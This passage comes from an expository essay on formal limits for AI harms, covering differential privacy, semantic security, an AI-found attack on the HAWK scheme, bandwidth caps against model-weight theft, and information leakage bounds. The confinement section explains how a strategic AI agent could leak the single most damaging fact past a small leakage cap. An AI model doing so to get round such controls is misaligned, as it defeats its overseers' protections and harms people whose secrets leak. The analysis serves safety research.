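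Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore calculate the joint penalty first, then divide it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. In this example, each robot would get 5. The shares add up to 10 because the formula divides a known total. Finding that total requires a central monitor with a model of the side effects, so the robots' separate scores can't replace an assessment of what they do together.

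A large impact isn't necessarily bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) compares a chemical reaction that produces toxic waste with one that produces harmless waste. A measure that counted only the amount of waste could not distinguish them, so the designer still has to specify which effects matter. An agent may also accept a penalty if the reward is large enough, so penalizing an action doesn't forbid it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language model agents and adjusts its strength over time. This limits the average rate of bad outcomes but doesn't rule out any particular one.

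### A conservation principle for language models

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proposes an explicit conservation principle. It treats a language model as an auction in which components, each with some knowledge, compete to influence the answer. *Semantic information conservation* requires the components' information contributions pᵢ to sum to zero, whatever the components report. For example, if one component supplies one fact (+1) and another supplies two (+2), the part that combines them absorbs three (−3). The principle is meant to keep the model from making up knowledge that none of its components supplied.

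This is a requirement that a designer places on a mechanism, not a law that Karpowicz found in language models. Karpowicz also requires that components report their knowledge truthfully, that every component with relevant knowledge benefit from taking part, and that the answer be the best the available knowledge allows. The main theorem shows that, under its assumptions, no mechanism can meet all four requirements when every component holds the same relevant fact and competes to supply it.

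Karpowicz also works through a tiny language model that continues "The quick brown" with "fox." The calculation has four channels, and a formula assigns each a number based on the probabilities that channel would give the next word. These numbers should add up to zero, but they add up to 5.563. Merging the two attention channels changes the total to about 3.726 with the same formula, although the model's output stays the same. By contrast, a machine's total energy is the same however an engineer divides the machine into parts. Karpowicz therefore treats the gap as a result of the accounting method, not as a sign that an answer is false.

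A stricter version of the principle would require a chain of reasoning to add no relevant information. Karpowicz proves that this would rule out all meaningful reasoning, and instead recommends allowing only answers that an approved body of evidence implies. This rule is an invariant, though not a numerical one. It requires answers to be supported by the evidence, not to be true or harmless, so a model could still repeat a mistake from an approved document.

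Even this kind of support doesn't add up document by document. Suppose one document says that a clinic closes on public holidays and another says that Monday is a public holiday. Neither implies that the clinic will be closed on Monday, but together they do. So an operator who approves documents one at a time can't tell what the model will be allowed to say.

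## Privacy and secrecy as harms with a measured budget

Whether a message breaches privacy or secrecy depends on what its reader already knows. Computer scientists have still put numerical limits on both kinds of breach, by replacing the harm people originally worried about with a narrower one that they could define without describing the reader.

### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for databases that publish statistics, such as a census. Under this standard, nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from the database that they couldn't have learned without it. The computer scientist Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet it.

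Her example is a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose Terry Gross considers her exact height private, and someone already knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself. But if the database gives the average as 66 inches, that person learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if her own height isn't in the database.

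The general proof constructs a similar hint for any private fact. For example, suppose a hospital will publish the number of patients it treated last year, and nobody outside can predict whether the number will be odd or even. Let r be 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. Let y be 1 if Ann has diabetes and 0 if she doesn't. Someone who knows both r and y tells an insurer only y xor r. As in secret sharing, the insurer learns nothing from this bit alone, but can work out y once the hospital publishes its number.

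The proof requires the database's answers to be hard to predict, as they would be for any useful database. Publishing approximate numbers doesn't avoid the result, because Dwork shows how to construct hints that still work when the answers are slightly wrong. A database could meet Dalenius's standard by publishing nothing, or only random numbers.

The theorem shows only that a damaging hint exists. An insurer is unlikely to receive a coded message about hospital statistics, but ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Ann smokes learns that she is at higher risk. Dalenius's standard counts this as a breach of her privacy even if she took no part in the study, so it would forbid a lot of useful medical research.

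### Differential privacy

Dwork's alternative, which she developed with Frank McSherry, limits only the difference that one person's data makes. A randomized procedure K gives *ε-differential privacy* if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The number e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε were 0, changing one record would never affect the results. Since one can turn any data set into any other by changing one record at a time, the results would then not depend on the data at all.

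The standard way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a hospital counts its patients with diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital adds a random whole number, positive or negative, that is most likely to be 0 and is e^0.5 (about 1.65) times less likely with each step away from 0. If the true count is 40 with Ann's record and 39 without it, including her record makes any published number at most 1.65 times as likely. The analysis therefore has an ε of 0.5. The published count is wrong by about 2 on average, whether the true count is 40 or 40,000, so the error matters much less in a count for a country than in one for a single ward.

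Privacy losses add up over successive analyses. Suppose the hospital publishes a second count, also with an ε of 0.5. The probability of any pair of results is the probability of the first result times the probability of the second given the first. Ann's record can multiply each of these two probabilities by at most 1.65, so it can multiply their product by at most 1.65 × 1.65, or about 2.7. That is e^1, so the two analyses together have an ε of 1.0. This holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

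The hospital can therefore set a budget. If it allows a total ε of 1.0, it can publish these two counts but must refuse a third. Adding up the losses can overstate the total, though. If the hospital publishes a separate count for each of ten age groups, addition gives an ε of 5. But Ann belongs to only one group, so adding or removing her record changes only one count, and the true total is 0.5.

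The limit also covers anything people later do with the results. Suppose an insurer consults the published counts before deciding whether to cover Ann, and would have a 10 percent chance of refusing her if her record were not included. With an ε of 1.0, including her record can raise that chance to at most 27 percent, whatever else the insurer knows.

Like the definitions of harm, this one compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Here the alternative is easy to specify without modeling Ann's life or the insurance market, because it is the same procedure run on the same data without one record.

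In exchange, differential privacy does not protect people against true general findings. Dwork acknowledges that a "bad disclosure can still occur." If an insurer raises Ann's premium because a study found that smoking causes cancer, she pays more whether or not she took part in the study. Differential privacy guarantees only that her participation made little difference to the result.

The protection also weakens quickly as a group grows. For c people, the factor is e^(cε), so the limit for a family of five is about 148 when ε is 1.0. Dwork accepts this because statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups, but a family with a hereditary disease might reasonably want more protection.

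### VaultGemma

Training a language model is also an analysis of data, and models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained from the start with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *VaultGemma*. At each of 100,000 steps, the training program works out how each passage in a large batch would change the model. It limits the size of each passage's contribution, sums the contributions and adds random noise. The privacy losses accumulate over the steps, and the team calculated the total more precisely than by simple addition.

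The total ε is at most 2, so including any one passage makes no outcome more than about 7.4 times as likely. The right side of the inequality also includes a small added allowance called δ (delta), which is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion.

This guarantee applies to a passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to a person. Someone whose address appears in many passages has weaker protection. Even identical passages count separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a passage, Dwork's formula for groups gives a factor of e^14, or more than a million, which is practically no guarantee.

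In practice, the model performed better than that. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, while every earlier Gemma model they tested produced some.

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It correctly answered 11 percent of the questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, VaultGemma scored 39 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 61 percent. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

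VaultGemma also makes more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, the checker accepted 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 percent, even though it came out in 2019, before any of the Wikipedia articles used for checking existed.

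These models differ in more than privacy, but a controlled experiment had a similar result. Ramesh and colleagues trained copies of one older model on the same articles with different privacy settings. On AI topics, the share of accepted claims was 37.7 percent without differential privacy and 31.6 percent with an ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9 percent before this training, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from the articles about AI when ε was 8. The noise that differential privacy adds appears to spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model makes something up instead of leaving the information out.

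In another test, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. Those numbers probably don't apply to VaultGemma, which had far more data and did learn many facts. But the experiment shows why some loss of useful knowledge is hard to avoid. Differential privacy limits the influence of every passage, whether it contains a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country. It is another over-approximation, since most of what it suppresses is harmless.

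### Semantic security

Encryption can meet a standard much like the one Dalenius wanted. Dwork explains that the sender of an encrypted message wants the recipient to learn everything and an eavesdropper to learn nothing, and only the recipient has the key. A public database has no such key, so the person it is meant to inform may also misuse it.

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) call an encryption system *semantically secure* if whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, they can also efficiently compute without it. They make this precise with guessing games. Suppose a bank sends its broker the message "buy" on 70 percent of days and "sell" on the rest. An eavesdropper who always guesses "buy" is right 70 percent of the time without seeing the encrypted message. If the system is secure, an eavesdropper who sees it and has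 realistic computing power can't do noticeably better.

The definition covers any question the eavesdropper might try to answer about the message, such as whether it mentions a certain company. The bank therefore doesn't have to decide which facts would be harmful to reveal. The broker can still decrypt the message and read everything.

Encryption of this kind has to be random. In *public-key* systems, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the recipient can decrypt it. If "buy" always had the same encrypted form, an eavesdropper could encrypt "buy" and compare the result with the bank's message.

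Goldwasser and Micali's own system encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a second number y. Suppose n is 21 and y is 5. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number that shares no prime factor with 21, squares it and takes the remainder after dividing by 21. The result is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5 before taking the remainder, which gives 5, 17 or 20. The recipient knows that 21 is 3 × 7, so she divides what she receives by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit is 0, and a remainder of 2 means it is 1.

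Anyone can factor 21, but real keys use enormous primes. Goldwasser and Micali prove that anyone who could efficiently break their system could also efficiently distinguish these two kinds of number without knowing the primes. They assume without proof that this is hard, noting that nobody had been able to prove strong enough lower limits on how much computation such problems require.

The definition therefore gives up protection against an eavesdropper with unlimited time. The encrypted message and the public key together determine the original message completely, so all the information has leaked, as measured in bits. Secrecy depends instead on the eavesdropper's budget of operations. The message stays secret if that budget is smaller than the minimum number of operations needed to break the encryption.

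Cryptographers usually estimate that minimum from the best method they know, and the estimate can be far below what the length of a key suggests. RSA, a widely used system, relies on factoring. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 862 binary digits. According to *New RSA number factored*, an RSA key of that length is only about as secure as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher, which corresponds to about 2^74 operations.

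### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed system for *digital signatures*, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It too relied on an assumed number of operations, though semantic security wasn't its goal because it didn't encrypt messages. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced that HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of its selection process.

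Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, note that HAWK's designers had based its security levels on the best attacks then known. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematical structure behind a key could recover the key much faster, but nobody knew how to find such a symmetry in HAWK.

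In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster key-recovery attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave occasional guidance. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions intended for use, Straznickas and Weis estimated that recovering a key takes at most 2^108 basic operations, down from 2^150. For the larger HAWK-1024, the estimate fell from 2^288 to 2^182.

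Anthropic describes this as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that the keys would have to double in size to restore the original security. The exponents themselves fell by 28 and 37 percent. Attacking HAWK-512 remains impractical, since a computer doing a billion billion operations per second would need about 10 million years. But the attack works on HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of under four hours on one server.

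HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the system the day after Anthropic published the result. Doubling the keys would have made HAWK safe again but too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says the attack showed a weakness in this design rather than in the underlying mathematics. He adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

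HAWK's 2^150 was only the work required by the best known method, not a proven minimum like the 98 joules for lifting the kilogram, so the attack didn't disprove any theorem. Any safety argument that relies on limiting an attacker's computing power has this weakness, and AI systems that search for better methods make it more serious. VaultGemma's guarantee is stronger in this respect, because it holds however much computing power the reader has.

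Still, HAWK's designers had stated their assumption precisely enough for others to test, and it failed before anyone deployed the system. An assumption about what a chatbot's users know or intend is much harder to test.

### A similar definition for deception

Differential privacy compares the results of an analysis with and without one person's record. Semantic security compares how well someone can guess facts about a message with and without seeing its encrypted form. Both comparisons take place inside a formal model, so nobody has to decide who a particular reader is or what they intend. A similar definition of deception would need a comparison that also leaves out most facts about the listener.

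One candidate requirement is that hearing from an AI system not make listeners worse at answering factual questions. This is roughly the reverse of semantic security, which requires that eavesdropping not make anyone better at answering them. But the candidate requirement can't hold for every listener. An eavesdropper can't extract information that is missing or would take too much computation to recover, whereas a listener can always misunderstand. Someone who took every "no" to mean "yes" would be misled by honest answers. So the developer would have to make assumptions about how listeners interpret what they hear.

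This test also misses some deception that Sahbane and colleagues' definition includes. In their war game, the signaller is strong 90 percent of the time and always defends. An opponent who guesses "strong" is right 90 percent of the time, with or without seeing the signal, so the signaller passes the test. Yet under their definition, a weak signaller that defends has deceived its opponent.

Another candidate, closer to differential privacy, is a limit that a developer could set on how much an AI system's answers depend on what it stands to gain from them. Suppose a chatbot that sells cars says that model A is safer than model B 30 percent of the time when it earns no commission, and 60 percent of the time when it earns a commission on model A. The commission doubles the probability of that answer, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.69. The developer can measure this without knowing anything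 about the customer, by running the chatbot on the same evidence with and without the commission.

Measuring the ratio for some questions doesn't guarantee it for the rest. Differential privacy gets its guarantee from noise, but adding noise to a chatbot's answers would make some of them false. It would be better to keep all information about the commission away from the part of the system that answers questions about safety. Its answers then couldn't depend on whether there was a commission, and ε would be 0.

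However, training could have given the chatbot a habit of favoring model A that this comparison wouldn't reveal. A chatbot would also have an ε of 0 if, with or without a commission, it told every customer that a crashed car had never been in an accident.

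## Limiting information

A developer can also cap how many bits pass into or out of an AI system, regardless of their content. The cap forbids a harm only if every way of causing it takes more bits than the cap allows. The easiest harm to forbid this way is the theft of a large AI model, which takes an enormous number of bits.

### Slowing the theft of a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 2 terabytes. If the computers that hold it can send out at most 1 megabyte a second, copying the whole model without compressing it would take about 23 days. If the company notices the theft after one day, the thief has 86 gigabytes, about 4 percent of the model, which isn't enough to run it.

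This limit holds regardless of how the thief got in or what they want the model for. It depends only on how fast data can leave, how soon somebody notices, and how small a useful copy can be.

Compressing the model by rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks it to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the copying time to under six days. Engineers know how small current methods can make a model, but nobody has proven that it can't be made smaller, so a cautious company would leave a wide margin. For example, if it might need a week to notice a theft, and a useful copy might be as small as 100 gigabytes, the cap would have to be below about 165 kilobytes a second.

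Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which restrict the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the company's model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, the security systems can block the traffic. These controls were among more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights.

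Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's other infrastructure. Introducing the limits also forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

### Limiting what a controller observes

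Developers could also cap the information that goes into an AI system, since it is hard to steer something without observing it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit of this kind for any *controller*, meaning anything that acts on a system to steer it, such as a thermostat. They measure control by how much the controller lowers the system's entropy, because steering a system into a chosen state makes its state less uncertain. The limit is

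ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is how far the system's entropy falls when the controller observes it before acting, and ΔH_open is the furthest it can fall when the controller acts without observing. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is how many bits the controller has gathered by observing.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without checking the switch, the entropy stays at 1 bit, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If the controller checks first, it gathers 1 bit of information. It can then choose to flip the switch only if it is off, so the switch always ends up on and its entropy falls to 0. If the controller's sensor is right only 90 percent of the time,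 it gathers about 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on 90 percent of the time, and its entropy falls by the same amount.

Touchette and Lloyd derive their limit from a conserved quantity, the entropy of a closed system. This entropy stays constant when the system is described in full detail, and rises only in descriptions that leave out details. They treat the controlled system, the controller and the surroundings as one closed system, so any entropy that the controlled system loses must reappear elsewhere, except for the amount that the controller's information accounts for.

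ΔH_open has to be the largest blind reduction from any starting point, not only from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One action moves it to a tray if it is in box 1 or 2, and another does so if it is in box 3 or 4. Taking either action blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that learns which pair of boxes holds the ball gathers 1 bit and can always move the ball to the tray, lowering the entropy to 0. This 2-bit reduction is more than 0.5 + 1. The theorem still holds because blind action can lower the entropy more from other starting points. For example, if the ball were in box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, the first action alone would lower the entropy by 1 bit.

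The limit is much less useful when the controller has more powerful actions. If the switch had a button that turned it on whatever its position, the controller could press the button without looking and lower the entropy by 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd explain that information is necessary in the original example only because neither action can move the switch to the same final position from both starting positions. Many harmful actions are like the button. For example, an AI agent can delete a file without knowing what it contains.

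Information matters more when a system keeps drifting away from where the controller wants it. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove that a controller holding a noisy system steady must use information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the control stopped. Suppose a switch flips by itself at random, once a second on average. By their formula, keeping it on 90 percent of the time takes at least 2.5 bits a second, and 99 percent takes at least 6.5. An AI system limited to 1 bit a second could keep the switch on at most about 78 percent of the time. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) point out that repeated measurements lower entropy only as far as they reveal something the earlier ones didn't.

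However, lowering entropy is not the same as doing harm. Suppose the switch controls a hospital ventilator. "Always on" and "always off" both have an entropy of 0, but only "always off" kills the patient. Touchette and Lloyd say that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy." Some harm, such as shuffling the hospital's records, raises entropy. Leighton and colleagues show that making a system's state more spread out than it would otherwise be can take no information. A cap on observation could therefore stop an AI system from doing harm that requires precise and continuous adjustment, but not from simply breaking things.

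### How much one bit can help an adversary

A cap of 1 megabyte a second can protect a large model but not a password, which takes only a few bytes. To protect small secrets, a developer needs to know how much an adversary could do with a few bits. *Leakage* is how much an output improves a recipient's knowledge of a secret or chance of guessing it.

The average number of bits revealed can be a misleading measure of leakage. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, illustrates this with the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith's example of a program that reveals an entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a 128-bit key, the program leaks 16 bits on average. A program that always revealed the same 16 bits of the key would have the same average. But someone with a single guess would find the key with a probability of at least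 1/8 using the first program and only 2^−112 using the second.

It is often better to measure how much a message increases what the adversary can expect to gain. Let g(w, x) be the adversary's gain from action w when the secret is x. For example, the gain could be 1 for guessing a key correctly and 0 otherwise, or it could be the value of what a burglar steals. Without any message, the best expected gain is

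V = max_w Σ P(x) g(w, x),

where the sum is over all possible secrets.

The "miracle" theorem limits how much a message can raise V, the expected gain. If gains are never negative, a message with N possible values multiplies V by at most N. A one-bit message has two possible values, so it can at most double V.

The proof for one bit is short. The adversary chooses one action to take if the message is 0 and another if it is 1. The action for 0 brings in gains only when the message is 0. Taking that action every time, without seeing the message, would bring in at least as much, because the additional cases can't reduce the gains. So the cases where the message is 0 contribute at most V to the expected total. The same is true of the cases where it is 1, so the expected total is at most 2V.

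The theorem holds regardless of what the adversary wants or already knows, so a developer doesn't have to describe either. It also holds however the sender chooses the message. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* extends the limit to secrets that the system never handled but that are correlated with its data. The limit therefore covers cases like Terry Gross's, where the average height of Lithuanian women could reveal her own height.

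How much protection this gives depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely codes and a burglar has one try. A one-bit message, such as whether the code is in the upper half, doubles the chance of success from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024, so the burglar will still almost certainly fail. But if the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, a one-bit message that gives the answer doubles the chance of guessing it from 1/2 to 1, which reveals the secret completely.

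If wrong guesses can lead to losses, there is no limit on the ratio. Suppose a drug has an even chance of passing a trial. A trader who buys the maker's shares beforehand will gain $100 if the drug passes and lose $98 if it fails, so the expected profit from buying without information is $1. A trader with a one-bit tip about the result buys only if the drug will pass, for an expected profit of $50, or 50 times as much. If the possible loss were $99.98, the expected profit without the tip would be 1 cent, and the tip would multiply it by 5,000. The proof above doesn't work here because the additional cases can now subtract from the total.

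Negative gains, which Alvim and colleagues call "mathematically problematic" for ratios, cause no such trouble for differences. The tip adds about $49 to the expected profit in the first version and about $50 in the second. The difference can also show how serious a leak is when the ratio doesn't. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system with 1,000 users reveals one random user's 10-bit password. This makes an adversary 1,024 times as likely to guess all the users' passwords, and also 1,024 times as likely to name a user and guess that user's password. But the first probability rises only from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, while the second rises from 1/1,024 to 1.

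A developer could therefore limit the difference instead of the ratio. But a one-bit cap alone doesn't limit the difference much. If gains range from zero to some maximum, the miracle theorem allows one bit to add up to half of that maximum, as it does for the yes-or-no question.

### When a small leak does great harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a small limit on leakage need not imply a small limit on harm. The *confinement problem*, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973, is how to stop a program that handles confidential data from leaking it to an outsider. If some leakage is unavoidable, the usual advice is to minimize it.

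An ordinary program that leaks data doesn't pick out the most damaging part. But Schroeder de Witt considers a *strategic* program, such as a capable AI agent, that can work out which fact would be most useful to the outsider and leak only that. Suppose a patient's medical record contains a million bits, and an employer wants to know only whether the patient has a certain illness. The answer takes up one bit, a millionth of the record, but the patient could lose a job if it leaked.

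Schroeder de Witt's claim is consistent with the miracle theorem, which limits harm only relative to what the outsider could have done anyway. A one-bit limit protects the code of a safe fairly well, even against a strategic program, but it doesn't protect a diagnosis with even odds at all. One bit can make an even bigger difference when mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a blackmailer who would go to prison after one false accusation might act only with the bit.

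However, Schroeder de Witt writes that even "negligible capacity" may be enough to cause serious damage. One bit is a tiny part of a medical record, but it is enough to reveal a yes-or-no diagnosis. If a message could multiply the employer's chance of guessing the diagnosis by at most 1.01, it could raise that chance only from 50 to 50.5 percent. A hundred such messages could together multiply it by up to about 2.7, more than the doubling needed for certainty, so the cap has to cover all the messages together.

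According to Schroeder de Witt, an argument that small leakage means small harm has to establish at least one of these conditions:

- The program is not strategic.
- The program and the outsider lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The limit on leakage is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary caps often satisfy the entropy condition when harm is spread over many bits, as in model theft, where a small part of the weights is of little use. The condition is much harder to satisfy for a single diagnosis, which can be revealed in a few bits.

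Meeting one of these conditions may still not be enough for a guarantee. A program with no aims could leak the diagnosis by accident, for example because the diagnosis is the first item in the record. Shared knowledge is also hard to rule out between AI agents, especially if they are copies of the same model. A limit just below the entropy of a fact protects the fact very little. A diagnosis with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, but a message that carries 0.9 bits about it could let the employer guess correctly almost 99 percent of the time.

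Elsewhere Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter requirement, that almost no information about the harmful fact gets through. This is closer to what a guarantee needs but hard to achieve in a system that has to produce useful output. He also expects the problem to get worse as AI systems improve, because more capable overseers would mainly improve at finding and reducing leaks, while more capable agents would improve at both choosing what to leak and using it.

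### Limiting answers to listed questions

A chatbot can't do its job under a cap of a few bits. If each word carries 10 bits, a 100-word answer carries 1,000 bits. The miracle theorem would then allow an adversary's success to increase by a factor of 2^1,000, a limit too loose to rule anything out. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting only what a chatbot's answers reveal about particular forbidden questions.

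Somebody first has to list the forbidden questions and specify a set A of forbidden answers to each. Let p(a) be the probability that the adversary gives to answer a before using the chatbot, and p′(a) the probability afterwards. The leakage is then

Σ p′(a) log₂(p′(a) / p(a)),

where the sum is over the answers in A.

Suppose a question has one forbidden answer, and an adversary's confidence in it rises from 10 to 90 percent. The leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. If the confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, it also grows ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.03 bits because the adversary still doesn't believe the answer.

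The sum includes only forbidden answers, so it doesn't count as leakage when people become more confident in any other answer. A chatbot could therefore protect a forbidden answer by persuading people of a false one. That may keep it from helping with weapons, but it would often be deception.

The guarantee limits the expected leakage to ε over k exchanges with the chatbot. It must hold for any k questions an adversary might ask and for every set of prior beliefs the developer considers possible. Glukhov and colleagues suggest achieving this by making the chatbot's responses partly random, much as differential privacy adds noise to statistics.

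Checking every combination of k questions would be impractical, but a theorem limits the total leak based on single exchanges. If each exchange leaks at most ε, then k exchanges leak at most kε plus a term for how the responses depend on one another. In secret sharing, where each part alone reveals nothing, ε is 0 and that term accounts for the entire secret. If the responses don't depend on one another in this way, the term is 0 and the total leak is at most kε.

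Even then, small leaks can add up to a large one. With an ε of 0.01 bits, the limit on the total leak over 1,000 exchanges is 10 bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 equally likely answers. The developer therefore also has to limit the number of exchanges, k, and count the questions of everyone who might pool what they learn.

The guarantee also allows rare but serious leaks, because it limits only the average leakage. Suppose a chatbot revealed which of 1,024 equally likely answers was correct in one exchange out of 100, and revealed nothing in the others. It would leak only about 0.1 bits per exchange on average.

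Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such guarantee also limits what harmless users can learn. They can learn at most ε bits plus two other terms. The first is how uncertain the answer to the user's question would be to someone who already knew the forbidden answer. The second is how much an adversary learns from the response about permitted answers. Suppose the list forbids explaining how to open a certain lock, and a locksmith asks about it to help someone who is locked out. Knowing the forbidden answer would settle the locksmith's question, so the first term is 0. The locksmith can learn little more than ε bits, unless the response is mostly about permitted answers. The limit is much looser for a user who wants a soup recipe, because someone who knew how to open the lock would still be uncertain about the recipe.

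The limit on usefulness is the lowest value of this sum across the questions on the list. Adding a question can lower the limit but never raise it, so a developer can't make the list very long just to be safe.

Glukhov and colleagues take the list as given. In practice, the company that runs the chatbot would have to write it, probably with advice from specialists who know which answers matter. Specialists and automated filters may disagree about what belongs on it. For their own tests, Glukhov and colleagues chose 744 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security from an existing collection. Domain experts hadn't considered these questions explicitly dangerous, but at least one of two automated filters flagged each one.

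The company could describe some forbidden answers in general terms, such as "every text that contains working malware," instead of listing each one. It would still need a way to recognize such texts, and it would have to decide what adversaries already know, which is the same problem as choosing the baseline for uplift. The miracle theorem avoids this second problem because it holds for every prior belief, but it applies equally to a soup recipe and a forbidden answer.

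For questions on the list, the proposal largely answers Schroeder de Witt's objection, because it limits leakage about the harmful fact itself. If the patient's diagnosis is a listed question, the proposal limits what the employer can learn about it, even though it takes up only a tiny part of the record. But the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous questions that nobody thought to list, including any that arise from the AI system's own discoveries.

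## Limiting compute

Limiting what a chatbot reveals about forbidden questions requires somebody to list the questions, while limiting compute, the number of calculations a computer performs, does not. Compute also resembles energy more closely than information does, because it is physical and easy to count, and it adds up exactly.

### Counting operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model, the total for training is roughly

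operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 35 days.

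Unlike harms, operations add up without interaction terms. Two training runs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each total 1.2 × 10²⁵, whatever the models can do. The running total never decreases, because nobody can undo an operation. But compute isn't conserved. Chips keep performing new operations for as long as they have power, so physics doesn't supply a budget and people have to set one.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

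Physics does set a minimum energy for one part of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is certainly 0, so the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, in the form of heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

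Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 240 million times the minimum for one bit. Turning two 16-bit numbers into one discards about 16 bits, so the chip uses about 15 million times the minimum for each operation. Newer chips are more efficient but still use far more than the minimum.

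A limit on electricity would therefore be a poor substitute for a limit on operations. On H100s running at full speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 2 gigawatt-hours. Landauer's minimum for the same work, at 16 erased bits per operation, is about 0.13 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a laptop for a few hours. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle use even less, because it can avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards.

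### The European threshold

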